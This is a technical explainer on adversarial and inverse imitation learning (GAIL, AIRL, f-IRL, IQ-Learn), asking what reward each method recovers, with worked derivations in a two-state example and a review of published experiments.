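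ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = Σ max over D of [ ρ_π(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_E(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ].

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier in which D(s,a) is the probability that the state-action pair (s,a) came from the learner. The discriminator now fills the opponent's role of setting the reward, which is −log D(s,a) for each pair.

Kang shows that when the occupancy measures sum to 1, the best classifier reaches a value of −log 4 plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. This divergence is the average of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences from their equal mixture, where the KL divergence of p from q is the sum of p log(p/q). It is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2 if they do not overlap. In the two-state world, if the expert goes to B with probability 0.622 and the learner flips a coin, the divergence is 0.0099 and the best possible classifier labels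 56 per cent of pairs correctly.

### One round of the algorithm

Ho and Ermon represent the policy and the discriminator as neural networks and repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, using these pairs and the expert's.
3. Treat log D as the cost and take one step that lowers the policy's expected cost. They use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single step.

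In the two-state world, the learner starts with a 0.5 probability of going to B from either state. It has a perfect discriminator in every round and uses −log D as the reward. Step 3 adds to each action's log-probability the discounted reward that the action earns under the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Over three rounds, the probability of going to B rises to 0.578, 0.606 and 0.616 in state A, and to 0.587, 0.611 and 0.619 in state B. Each round evaluates the current policy but does not search for the optimal one. Full planning would overshoot because, without an entropy bonus, the best policy for the first round's reward is to go to B every time.

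GAIL still has to optimise a policy, which takes most of the computation in large problems. But it optimises one policy once, against a cost that changes during training, whereas a nested method runs the optimisation to convergence for every candidate cost. Ho and Ermon found that GAIL needed about as many environment steps as TRPO had needed to train the expert on the true cost. A nested search over a hundred costs, each solved from scratch, would need roughly a hundred times as many. GAIL also doesn't need a model of the transition probabilities, but it does need an environment or simulator to act in, so, as Kang points out, a fixed record of the expert's behaviour isn't enough.

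### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. They trained experts with TRPO on each task's true cost and recorded trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs. The learners received 1 to 10 trajectories on the simplest tasks, 4 to 25 on most others and 80 to 240 for the humanoid. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two forms of apprenticeship learning.

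With four trajectories of a running robot called HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 4,516, behavioural cloning −494 and the expert 4,463. With 80 humanoid trajectories, GAIL scored 10,201, behavioural cloning 1,397 and the expert 9,575. Both apprenticeship methods did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot called Ant. On Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, GAIL scored −67 from four trajectories, worse than behavioural cloning at −11 and a random policy at −43. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment, taking 25 million steps on HalfCheetah to imitate about 200 expert pairs.

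All these scores rate the learned policy on the true cost. None of them measures whether the discriminator resembles that cost.

### What the optimal discriminator contains

Ho and Ermon train the discriminator to label the learner's pairs 1, whereas Kang and most later authors use 1 for the expert's. The rest of this section follows the later convention, so D is now the probability that a pair came from the expert.

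For a single state-action pair, the classifier maximises ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Setting the derivative ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D) to zero gives

D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π) and log(D/(1 − D)) = log(ρ_E/ρ_π).

The discriminator's log-odds are thus the log ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's. They are the sum of a state term, log ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s), and an action term, log π_E(a|s)/π(a|s), both of which depend on the current policy. The table gives the log-odds in the two-state world for three learners, which go to B from either state with probability 0.5, 0.622 or 0.8. The last row shows the result of running the soft-optimal planner with each column as the reward.

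| | True reward | Learner at 0.5 | Learner at 0.622 | Learner at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in A | 0 | −0.366 | 0 | 0.773 |
| Moving from A | 0 | 0.134 | 0 | −0.113 |
| Staying in B | 1 | 0.438 | 0 | −0.502 |
| Moving from B | 1 | −0.062 | 0 | 0.384 |
| Planned probability of going to B | 0.622 | 0.657 | 0.500 | 0.253 |

With the same expert throughout, staying in B has the highest log-odds when the learner visits B too rarely and the lowest when it visits B too often. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, D is 1/2 everywhere, so every pair has the same log-odds. None of the three columns belongs to the expert's shaping class, since planning on them gives 0.657, 0.500 and 0.253 instead of 0.622. Kang concludes that the log-odds are "not a reward". According to *f-IRL* (2020), adversarial methods of this kind cannot recover a reward, because the optimal discriminator ends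 at 1/2.

The duality guarantees a cost function only if the learner keeps its full entropy bonus. At the exact solution, the learner's policy is then soft-optimal for the reward read off the discriminator. But this policy differs from the expert's, because GAIL's regulariser penalises a mismatch without ruling it out, and the entropy bonus pulls the learner towards random choice. In the two-state world, the learner would settle at about 0.55. A smaller bonus brings it closer to the expert's 0.622 and D closer to 1/2, so the cost signal weakens as imitation improves. Ho and Ermon set the bonus to zero on every task except Reacher, where a weight of 0.001 helped slightly.

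### One discriminator, several rewards

When the discriminator D is trained to output 1 for expert data, GAIL's reward is −log(1 − D). Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, instead write it as log D, a different function that Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list separately as "GAIL-heuristic". The two papers seem to contradict each other about GAIL because they use different formulas for its reward, and each description fits its own formula. Ghasemipour and colleagues write that GAIL only discourages visiting a state-action pair more often than the expert does, while Chirra and colleagues write that it only encourages visits to pairs the learner has neglected.

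Ghasemipour and colleagues also worked out which divergence each adversarial method minimises. AIRL, whose discriminator has a special structure meant to recover a reward, minimises the KL divergence of the learner's visits from the expert's. Their own variant, FAIRL, minimises the KL divergence of the expert's visits from the learner's. Both fit Ho and Ermon's framework, each with a different regulariser. In the table, ℓ stands for the log-odds, and the last two columns give the rewards for the learner that flips a coin.

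| Method | Divergence | Reward | Staying in A | Staying in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Jensen-Shannon | log(1 + e^ℓ) | 0.527 | 0.936 |
| GAIL-heuristic | unnamed | −log(1 + e^−ℓ) | −0.893 | −0.498 |
| AIRL | KL of learner from expert | ℓ | −0.366 | 0.438 |
| FAIRL | KL of expert from learner | −ℓe^ℓ | 0.254 | −0.679 |

FAIRL reverses the others' ranking by rewarding staying in A more than staying in B, although it uses the same discriminator and is also meant to match the expert's distribution. Its first policy step would lead away from the expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe this as approaching the expert's distribution from the outside in.

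Matching the expert's states mattered more than the choice of divergence. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924, while behavioural cloning scored −62. These experiments used only three random seeds per method, but the gap to behavioural cloning is far too large for that to matter much. Behavioural cloning and FAIRL both use the KL divergence of the expert from the learner, but cloning applies it only to the choice of action in states the expert visited. For the coin-flipping learner in the two-state world, FAIRL's divergence is 0.040, of which 0.030 comes from the actions and 0.010 from the states.

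### Discriminator outputs as rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats the discriminator as a training signal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls it a "reward-like signal", and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) calls it an "adaptive reward signal". The 2026 method adds a second term that trains the policy on actions directly. For the walking robots in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025), the discriminator's reward covers only how closely the movement resembles the demonstrations. A separate, hand-written reward specifies the task, including forward speed and penalties for drifting sideways.

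Chirra and colleagues went furthest in treating the reward formula as a free design choice. They had a language model write 200 candidate functions of the log-odds ℓ, trained a policy with each on a small version of Space Invaders, and kept the functions whose policies came closest to the expert's visits. The best function was 0.5 · sigmoid(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. On that game it reduced the distance to the expert's visits by 20 per cent compared with GAIL and raised the score by 12.5 per cent. It also did well on games and robots outside the search, but it beat GAIL under only three of five ways of regularising the discriminator.

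Chirra and colleagues' explanation for the improvement concerns the values the reward function assigns, and has little to do with what the expert wants. At log-odds of −2, which they associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL still gives a reward of 0.127, while the new function gives 0.002. The sign of the reward also matters. AIRL and GAIL-heuristic did badly on games that can end early, probably because their rewards are mostly negative and an agent can avoid them by ending the game. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that their function corresponds to no valid divergence and so lacks a convergence guarantee. They also distinguish their aim, stable imitation, from inferring the expert's reward, since a formula chosen for stable training can work very well without revealing anything about the expert's goal.

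### Why matching visits does not impose the Bellman equation

A reward and a value function have to agree in every state. Kang shows that matching the expert's visits does not ensure this, so a Q-function fitted alongside GAIL would not yield a reward. For any function Q, the average of Q(s,a) − γE[Q(s′,a′)] over a policy's visits equals 1−γ times the average Q at the start, because all later terms cancel. Two policies with the same visits therefore have the same average, but this average gives no information about individual states.

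In the two-state world with a reward of 1 in B and no entropy bonus, a Q of 0.622 for every state and action is useless because it makes all actions equally good. This Q exceeds what the Bellman equation requires by 0.311 in A and falls short by 0.689 in B. The expert spends 0.689 of its discounted time in A and 0.311 in B, so the average error is zero, and a method that checks only the average error would accept this Q. GAIL's discriminator doesn't involve Q, and its output for one state has no direct connection to its output for the next.

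Matching the expert's visits guarantees matching performance. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) show in *Matching Multiple Experts* that if the absolute differences between two occupancy measures add up to ε, and no single reward exceeds 1 in size, the discounted rewards of the two policies differ by at most ε/(1−γ). For the learner that flips a coin, ε is 0.245 and the bound is 0.490, while the actual gap is 0.122. The bound holds for every reward function that meets this condition, so an imitator can do well without knowing which one the expert has. It doesn't indicate what the imitator would do in states that the expert never visits.

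### A divergence is not a reward likelihood

Computing a reward likelihood requires a candidate reward and a planner. GAIL's objective uses neither and only compares the learner's visits with the expert's. When training succeeds, the divergence is zero and D = 1/2, whether the expert's reward in B is 1 or −1.

Some of the other objectives are close to a likelihood. Behavioural cloning maximises the policy likelihood, and FAIRL's divergence extends this to the states the learner reaches. Both score a policy without measuring whether any simple goal would produce it.

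An analyst could try to get a reward likelihood by freezing the discriminator, choosing one of the formulas in the table above and planning on the resulting reward. This reintroduces one run of the planner, and the answer depends on when training stopped. At a perfect match, every formula gives a constant reward, so the planner chooses each action with equal probability. It assigns the four choices from the first section (to B, two stays, back to A) a probability of 0.063, the same as for an agent with no goal, although the learned policy itself assigns them 0.091. The trained discriminator therefore gives no code length for describing the behaviour in terms of a goal.

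## Can a structured discriminator separate the reward from the dynamics?

Once imitation has succeeded, GAIL's discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so it gives no information about the expert. AIRL also trains the learner against a discriminator, but it includes the learner's action probabilities in the discriminator's formula. The learned part of the formula then ends training with a definite value that depends only on the expert's behaviour, and under some conditions this value contains the reward.

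### The policy as a sampler

The idea comes from guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016. They used the trajectory model from Ziebart's 2008 paper, in which the probability of a trajectory τ grows with exp R(τ), where R(τ) is its total reward. Apart from terms that do not involve the reward, the log-likelihood of a recorded trajectory is R(τ) − log Z. The normalising constant Z is the sum of exp R(τ) over all possible trajectories, weighted by the dynamics. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, log Z is the soft value of the initial state, which is the part of the likelihood that requires planning.

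Guided cost learning estimates Z by sampling instead. It runs some policy in the environment and gives each trajectory the weight exp R(τ) divided by the probability of the actions taken. The average weight is Z. The dynamics cancel because the same environment produces the samples.

Suppose an agent in the two-state world starts in A and makes two decisions, without discounting. Two of the four possible trajectories have a total reward of 0 and the other two have 1, so Z = 2 + 2e ≈ 7.44. If the sampling policy chooses uniformly at both steps, the weights are 4 for a reward of 0 and 10.87 for a reward of 1. Their average is Z, but any single sample is far off. The soft-optimal policy goes to B first with probability 0.731 and then chooses uniformly, which gives every trajectory a weight of exactly Z.

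A better policy is therefore a better sampler, and the method can improve the policy a little between reward updates instead of solving the full planning problem each time. An imperfect policy makes the estimate noisier, but the importance weights correct for the imperfection on average. Early policies rarely act like the expert, so the method, as Fu and colleagues describe it, draws half of its samples from a rough model of the demonstrations.

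Later in 2016, Finn, Christiano and colleagues recast this scheme as a contest with a discriminator of the form

D(τ) = exp f(τ) / (exp f(τ) + π(τ)),

where π(τ) is the probability of the learner's actions along the trajectory. The learner knows this number, so training only has to find f. At the optimum, f(τ) = R(τ) − log Z, which is the total reward up to a constant.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues proposed this discriminator but did not test it. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, with 50 demonstrations per task, it failed on every task except balancing a pendulum. It scored 461 on the four-legged Ant, where GAIL scored 1,359, and −671 on HalfCheetah, where GAIL scored 1,643. Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting, since a discriminator that judges whole trajectories has few examples to learn from.

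### One transition at a time

AIRL applies the same formula to single state-action pairs:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)), so log(D/(1 − D)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The learner receives these log-odds as its reward. The term −log π(a|s) averages to the entropy of the learner's policy, so the learner maximises f plus entropy. This is soft-optimal planning with f as the reward, except that the learner takes only a small step before the discriminator changes again, as in GAIL.

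Kang points out that the one-step formula does not follow from the trajectory version. A classifier that sees only one transition also has to consider how often each agent reaches the state. The best log-odds are the log ratio of the expert's visits to the learner's, as for GAIL, and adding log π(a|s) gives

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)).

The learner's action probabilities cancel, so the learner affects f only through the states it visits. This effect disappears when its state visits match the expert's, so at equilibrium f is log π_E(a|s), the expert's soft advantage.

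If f can take any value for each state-action pair, AIRL's discriminator can represent the same classifiers as GAIL's. AIRL's formula only supplies the known term log π, so that training doesn't have to learn it.

### Swapping the actions

In the two-state world, f ends at −0.474 for going to B and −0.974 for going to A, from either state. As the second section showed, these log-probabilities, unlike GAIL's log-odds, belong to the expert's shaping class.

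If the effects of the two actions are swapped, "stay" takes the agent to the other state and "move" keeps it where it is. An agent with the true reward swaps its choices too and still goes to B with probability 0.622. An agent that plans on f still chooses "move" in A and "stay" in B, each with probability 0.622. Both choices now lead to A, so it goes to B with probability 0.378. Its discounted reward from A is 0.378, compared with 0.5 for an agent that chooses actions uniformly at random.

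So an entangled reward like this one can be worse than no reward when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues construct a similar three-state case in which the swap sends the agent back to a penalised state forever.

### Splitting the score into a reward and a potential

To separate the reward from the dynamics, AIRL restricts f to the form

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is supposed to end up as the reward, while h absorbs the potential shaping. Training fits both at the same time. AIRL's central theorem is that g equals the true reward up to a constant if four conditions hold:

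1. The true reward and g both depend only on the current state.
2. Transitions are deterministic.
3. Chains of links connect all states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to both. Every state must also be the successor of some state.
4. Training reaches the exact equilibrium, so f equals the soft advantage on every transition.

Fu and colleagues call the rule about links the decomposability condition. Kang adds the requirement about successors and works out the constants. The proof is short. Write T(s,a) for the next state. The soft advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(T(s,a)) − V(s). Set this equal to f, and let δ = g − r and Δ = h − V be the errors in the two learned functions. For every state and action,

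δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(T(s,a)) = 0.

The first two terms don't depend on the action, so Δ must have the same value in every state that s can lead to. The links extend this equality to all states, which makes Δ a constant c. The equation then gives δ = (1−γ)c, so g = r + (1−γ)c and h = V + c.

In the two-state world, staying in A gives the equation g(A) − 0.5h(A) = −0.974, and moving gives g(A) + 0.5h(B) − h(A) = −0.474. Subtracting the first from the second gives h(B) − h(A) = 1, and the equations for B give g(B) − g(A) = 1. If training ends with h(A) = 0, g is −0.974 in A and 0.026 in B. After the swap, an agent that plans on g goes to B with the correct probability, 0.622.

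This proof does not depend on the discriminator. Kang notes that economists estimate the soft advantage directly from recorded behaviour. In a small deterministic environment, an analyst could fit the expert's policy by behavioural cloning, solve the linear equations for g and h, and obtain the same reward without adversarial training. AIRL can fit g and h in large environments, but it extracts no more information about the reward from the expert's behaviour.

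### If the reward depends on the action

If g can depend on the action as well as the state, every reward in the expert's shaping class fits perfectly with a suitable h. With h = V, g is the true reward, and with h = 0, it is the entangled reward that failed the swap. The discriminator's objective has the same value for both, so the learned reward depends on incidental features of training, such as the starting values.

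Restricting g to states removes this freedom, but a perfect fit does not show that the true reward depends only on the state. An expert who gets a reward of 0.5 for choosing "move" in A or "stay" in B behaves in the original world just like one who gets 1 in B. AIRL returns a reward of 1 in B for both. After the swap, that reward predicts that the first expert will go to B with probability 0.622, but the correct probability is 0.378. In a deterministic world, an anchor action can replace the state-only assumption, as Kang notes, but the accuracy of the recovered reward then depends on the reward assumed for the anchor action.

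Fu and colleagues also claim a converse, that a reward which induces the right policy under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds for rewards that are functions of (s,a), the case their proof covers. It is too strong for rewards that can also depend on the next state, because shaping computed from the actual next state doesn't change the optimal policy under any dynamics. An analyst who has the right g can therefore transfer either g alone or all of f(s,a,s′).

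### Random transitions

If "move" fails half the time, as in earlier examples, the expert now chooses the action that favours B with probability 0.583. Its soft advantage for moving from A is therefore −0.540, whether or not the move succeeds. But f is higher by γ(h(B) − h(A)) when the move succeeds than when it fails. These two values of f are equal only if h is the same in A and B, and then f is also the same for moving and staying. The expert doesn't choose those two actions equally often, so no choice of g and h gives the exact equilibrium.

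There is still an equilibrium between the discriminator and the learner. At this equilibrium, g is only about 0.42 higher in B than in A, although the true difference is 1, and the learner chooses the favourable action with probability 0.535. The discriminator predicts the expert's preference for an action from where the action happened to lead, and the random outcomes make the estimated effect too small, as noise in the input of a regression does.

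A variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), which Kang discusses, replaces h(s′) with its average over next states under a learned transition model. If the model is correct, the variant recovers the reward of 1 in this example. Unlike plain AIRL, it requires estimating the transitions.

The averaging makes an exact equilibrium possible, but it doesn't guarantee a unique reward. For example, suppose there are three states, left, middle and right. From any of them, one action leads to the middle and the other leads to the left or the right with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward on the right and subtracting 1 on the left changes none of the agent's choices, because the two changes cancel on average. But the new reward could change the agent's choices if some action led reliably to the right.

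All three places are linked, so this world satisfies the decomposability condition. It is a counterexample to a theorem by Fu and colleagues that does not require deterministic transitions. Their proof assumes that the potential must be equal in all successor states, but only its average has to be the same for every action. Kang therefore replaces decomposability with the stronger condition that only constant functions may have the same average next value under every action.

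### Missing links and unfinished training

If the links leave the states in separate groups, as for the worker who alternates between day and night, each group has its own constant. A state that the agent never enters causes a different problem. For example, if the two-state world also has a starting state S that the agent leaves for A or B and never returns to, no equation includes h(S) as the value of a next state. An equal error in h(S) can therefore cancel any error in g(S). These errors are harmless until a change in the environment lets the agent return to S.

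The fourth condition is never met exactly. Until the learner matches the expert, the term log ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s), which depends only on the state, ends up in g. The table shows what a perfect discriminator returns in the original two-state world for three learners, and what the soft-optimal planner does with the result. The last column repeats the figures for GAIL's log-odds.

| Learner's probability of going to B | g(B) − g(A) | Planned probability from g | Planned probability from GAIL's log-odds |
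|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.304 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| 0.622 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.611 | 0.576 | 0.253 |

AIRL's reward is wrong in the first and last rows, but it still favours B. GAIL's log-odds no longer favour B when the learner matches the expert, and they favour the alternative when the learner overshoots. Taking log π out of the learned part therefore makes the result much less sensitive to when training stops.

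Fu and colleagues observe that, in practice, a learned reward often explains behaviour only near the current policy, because the discriminator loses the signal it gave earlier policies. The reward is then a poor guide for training a new agent from scratch. They reduce the problem by also training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations.

### Transfer to changed worlds

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random worlds with 16 states and four actions. Any action in one state earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned nothing. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained new agents on both rewards. Agents trained on the state-only reward performed optimally, while those trained on the other reward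 did only slightly better than agents acting at random.

This agrees with the theorem, but the test was easy because the true reward was state-only and the worlds were small enough to compute the policy with soft value iteration. It is also unclear from the description whether the transitions were deterministic. If they were random, the theorem does not cover this success, since it assumes deterministic dynamics, and the two-state example suggests that the result would not hold in general.

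In the second test, a point mass had to reach a goal in a maze. During training, the agent had to get past a wall through an opening on the left. The opening then moved to the right, so repeating the old path led into the wall. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. A policy learned with GAIL and reused unchanged scored −29.9, and the trajectory-based method scored about −40 whether or not its reward was state-only.

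In the third test, the Ant learned to run with four working legs, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled the front two. An agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs. It averaged 130.3 over five runs. The transferred GAIL policy scored −58.8 and the trajectory-based method about −44, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5. AIRL's reward thus closed about half the gap between the transferred GAIL policy and the agent trained on the true reward.

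The state-only restriction probably explains much of the transfer, but in the maze and Ant experiments g was also restricted to a linear function of the state, whereas h was a two-layer neural network. A linear g has little capacity to encode a path or a gait. The experiments do not compare it with a more flexible g, so we can't tell how much of the transfer came from each restriction.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also makes imitation worse in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward that could depend on the action and 892 with a state-only reward, compared with 1,811 for the expert. On the unmodified Ant, the figures were 1,239 and 1,089. An analyst who does not know whether the true reward is state-only has to choose between better imitation in the original environment and a better chance that the learned reward will transfer to a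 new one.

### Training a new agent on the recovered reward

The 2020 paper *f-IRL* tests the learned reward directly by discarding the original policy, training a new agent on the fixed reward until convergence, and scoring that agent on the true reward. A method fails this test if its reward works only during the training run that produced it, even if its policy imitates the expert well.

*f-IRL* proposes a method for this that does not need h. It assumes a state-only reward and looks for one whose soft-optimal agent visits each state as often as the expert does. Its gradient raises the reward on trajectories that pass through states the current agent visits too rarely. In the original two-state world, each difference in reward between the states leads to a different amount of time in B, so only a difference of 1 matches the expert's 0.311.

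This brings back part of the inner planning loop. The gradient is valid only for a soft-optimal agent, so the algorithm runs reinforcement learning on the current reward before every reward update. In return, the final policy is soft-optimal for the final reward by construction, whereas AIRL achieves this only at equilibrium. The claim that the reward is correct up to a constant relies on the AIRL theorem, so it also requires a state-only true reward and suitable transitions.

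The retraining tests used simulated robots, with one expert trajectory per task. *f-IRL* reports that its rewards can train new agents, help with tasks where rewards are hard to find by exploration, and transfer behaviour to changed dynamics. All the competing methods also used state-only inputs, which makes the comparison fairer. AIRL imitated poorly even after extensive tuning, although the version tested used a different policy optimiser from the original.

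### A condition that ignores the actions

Several later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred badly. Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers defend the method, arguing that the problem often comes from the choice of policy optimiser and rarely from the environment.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the decomposability condition with one on a matrix P. Its entries are the probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another in one step, averaged over the expert's actions. They claim the reward can be recovered up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this condition necessary and sufficient. They prove that a large random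 P almost always satisfies it, and their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this.

But the condition is not sufficient, because averaging over actions removes information that identification needs. Suppose that in the two-state world each action leads to A or B with equal probability. P − I then has rank 1, as required. But the agent's choices don't affect where it goes, so with any state-only reward it chooses each action with equal probability, and its behaviour carries no information about the reward.

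The rank condition isn't necessary either. In a three-state example from the earlier paper, the agent never leaves two of the states, and from the third it goes to each of the three with probability 1/3. The rank is 1 rather than 2, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. But suppose the third state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different one of the three states. An expert who chooses these actions equally often must value the three states equally, which determines the reward up to a constant.

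The error is in the last step of the proof, which considers shaping that leaves the reward unchanged, whereas identification depends on shaping that changes the reward but not the policy. The random matrices are also a poor model of mazes and robots, where most states lead to only a few neighbours. Zhang and colleagues allow for obstacles, but their proof covers only a limited number. Their result therefore does not show that environments are usually suitable for AIRL.

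### The policy optimiser

The second claim concerns soft actor-critic (SAC), an optimiser that reuses old data and adds its own entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL imitates experts faster and better with SAC than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from fresh data. But they argue that SAC adds an unwanted term to the recovered reward, the expected log-probability of the expert's next action, which depends on the expert's policy.

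Their theorem assumes that the expert maximises reward alone, while the learner's objective also includes an entropy bonus. This expert always chooses the best action unless there is a tie, and an action chosen with probability one has a log-probability of zero. The contaminating term therefore vanishes in most of the cases the theorem covers. AIRL's derivation instead assumes a soft-optimal expert. The learner needs an entropy bonus to match that expert, so the bonus is not a problem in itself.

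A more likely problem is that the learner receives the entropy bonus twice, because AIRL's log-odds already contain −log π and SAC adds its own entropy term. If both bonuses have a weight of 1 in the original two-state world, training settles on a learner that goes to B with probability 0.570 and a reward difference of 1.126. The learner is too random, which leads the discriminator to overestimate the reward difference. This violates the fourth condition, although the error is modest here and the reward still depends only on the state.

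In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues argue instead that learning from old data can require corrections for the difference between the old and current policies, and that these corrections make the updates noisier. This is true of methods that use such corrections, but standard SAC does not use them, so the argument explains little about SAC.

To fix this, they use PPO while AIRL recovers the reward, then SAC to train the new agent. Both papers tested this on five transfers, with five random seeds each. Three transfers changed the maze, one repeated the disabled Ant, and one doubled the length of the Ant's legs. The hybrid did best overall and came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards recovered with SAC transferred poorly whichever optimiser trained the new agent.

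These results support the remedy even though the theory behind it is weak. Using PPO for both stages worked about as well as the hybrid on the simplest maze, but not on the other four transfers, although both used the same method to recover the reward. A low transfer score can therefore come from an optimiser that fails to find good behaviour in the new environment, even if the reward is right. Comparing the score with that of an agent trained on the true reward with the same optimiser, as Fu and colleagues did for the disabled Ant, helps to show whether the reward or the optimiser is at fault.

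## What reward does a directly learned soft Q-function imply?

GAIL and AIRL train a policy against a separate classifier, which can be unstable. Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) instead trains a single soft Q-function and computes both the policy and the reward from it. Unlike GAIL's output, this reward satisfies the soft Bellman equation by construction. But the expert's behaviour still leaves one number per state undetermined, and IQ-Learn sets these numbers by penalising large rewards.

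### Reading the reward off the values

Ziebart's loop takes a reward and solves the soft Bellman equation for Q. If Q is already known, the same equation gives the reward directly:

r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)].

In the two-state world, moving from A has a Q-value of 1.474 and leads to B, which has a value of 2.948. The reward for moving is therefore 1.474 − 0.5 · 2.948 = 0, as it should be.

Garg and colleagues define this step for any fixed policy π. They replace V(s) with V^π(s), the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) over the policy's actions, and call the map from Q to the reward the inverse soft Bellman operator. Let P^π be the matrix that averages over the next state and the policy's next action. In matrix form,

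r = Q − γP^π(Q − log π), so Q = log π + (I − γP^π)⁻¹(r − log π).

For a fixed policy π, rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one because γ is below 1. IQ-Learn only has to compute r from Q, which takes one average over next states, whereas computing Q from r requires solving a linear system over all state-action pairs.

### One objective for Q

Garg and colleagues start from Ho and Ermon's problem, written in terms of rewards. The goal is to find the reward that maximizes the expert's margin over the best other policy, minus a penalty on the reward. Finding that best policy for each reward is the inner planning loop.

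Once Q is the variable, this step has a closed-form solution. V^π(s) is highest when π is the softmax of Q, the policy proportional to exp Q(s,a), so the softmax is the strongest rival. With a squared penalty of weight λ, the max-min problem becomes a maximisation over Q alone:

J(Q) = E_exp[r_Q(s,a)] − (1−γ)E₀[V(s)] − λE_exp[r_Q(s,a)²].

Here E_exp averages over the expert's occupancy measure and E₀ over the start states. Ziebart's loop had to plan to compute the value at the start, whereas IQ-Learn computes it as the log of a sum of exponentials of the current Q-values.

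Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave for penalties under which a higher implied reward never lowers the objective. The squared penalty meets this condition only while the reward is below 1/(2λ). The optimum lies in that region, but J may not be concave outside it.

With a finite set of actions, each update has three steps:

1. Draw expert transitions (s,a,s′) and, if the learner can act in the environment, an equal number of its own.
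2. Compute V at s and s′ from the current Q, and then the implied reward Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for the expert's transitions.
3. Take one gradient step on Q that increases J.

Garg and colleagues estimate the start-state term, (1−γ)E₀[V(s)], by averaging V(s) − γV(s′) over a policy's visits. The two are equal for any policy, by the same cancellation as in the discussion of GAIL. Using whole trajectories avoids overfitting V at the few start states in the data. With continuous actions, the sum of exponentials is intractable, so they use SAC to train a separate policy to approximate the softmax of Q.

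IQ-Learn imitates well from little data. With one demonstration of the simulated humanoid, it scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) treats IQ-Learn as a representative method for learning rewards from demonstrations and describes it as a way to address the instability of adversarial training.

### Without the penalty, the objective is a log-likelihood

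Kang shows what J measures once the penalty is removed. Apply the cancellation identity to the expert's own visits and subtract:

E_exp[Q(s,a) − γV(s′)] − E_exp[V(s) − γV(s′)] = E_exp[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_exp[log π_Q(a|s)],

where π_Q is the softmax of Q. With exact expectations, the unpenalised objective is the expected log-likelihood of the expert's actions, the same policy likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises. The discount factor and the next state have both dropped out.

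*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the version with γ = 1 and deterministic transitions to recover step-by-step rewards from demonstrations. The values then cancel along each complete trajectory, not just on average, if the final state has a value of zero.

If the method learns only from the expert's record, all information about the dynamics enters through the penalty. Garg and colleagues tested the effect of this information on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with one expert trajectory. Training was stable at γ = 0.99, but the learner's performance declined sharply at γ = 0, which removes the next state from the penalty.

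A learner that can act in the environment also gets data from states missing from the expert's recorded trajectories. Garg and colleagues built a three-state world in which the expert's first action leads to a side state half the time, but the single recorded trajectory never goes there. Behavioural cloning learned the wrong action in the side state and scored 54 out of a possible 100 points, while IQ-Learn scored 100. This is consistent with Kang's result, because exact expectations over the expert's behaviour would include the side state.

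The likelihood depends only on differences between Q-values within a state. Adding any function c(s) to Q(s,a) therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged, while the implied reward changes only by potential-based shaping. Kang confirms that the average reward and the start-state term change by the same amount and cancel.

Suppose the expert in the two-state world starts in B with probability 0.622, so that start states have the same distribution as successor states. Under the true Q-function, the average reward is 0.622 and the start-state term is 1.285, so their difference is −0.663. If both Q-values in B rise by 10, the two terms become 3.735 and 4.398, and the difference is still −0.663.

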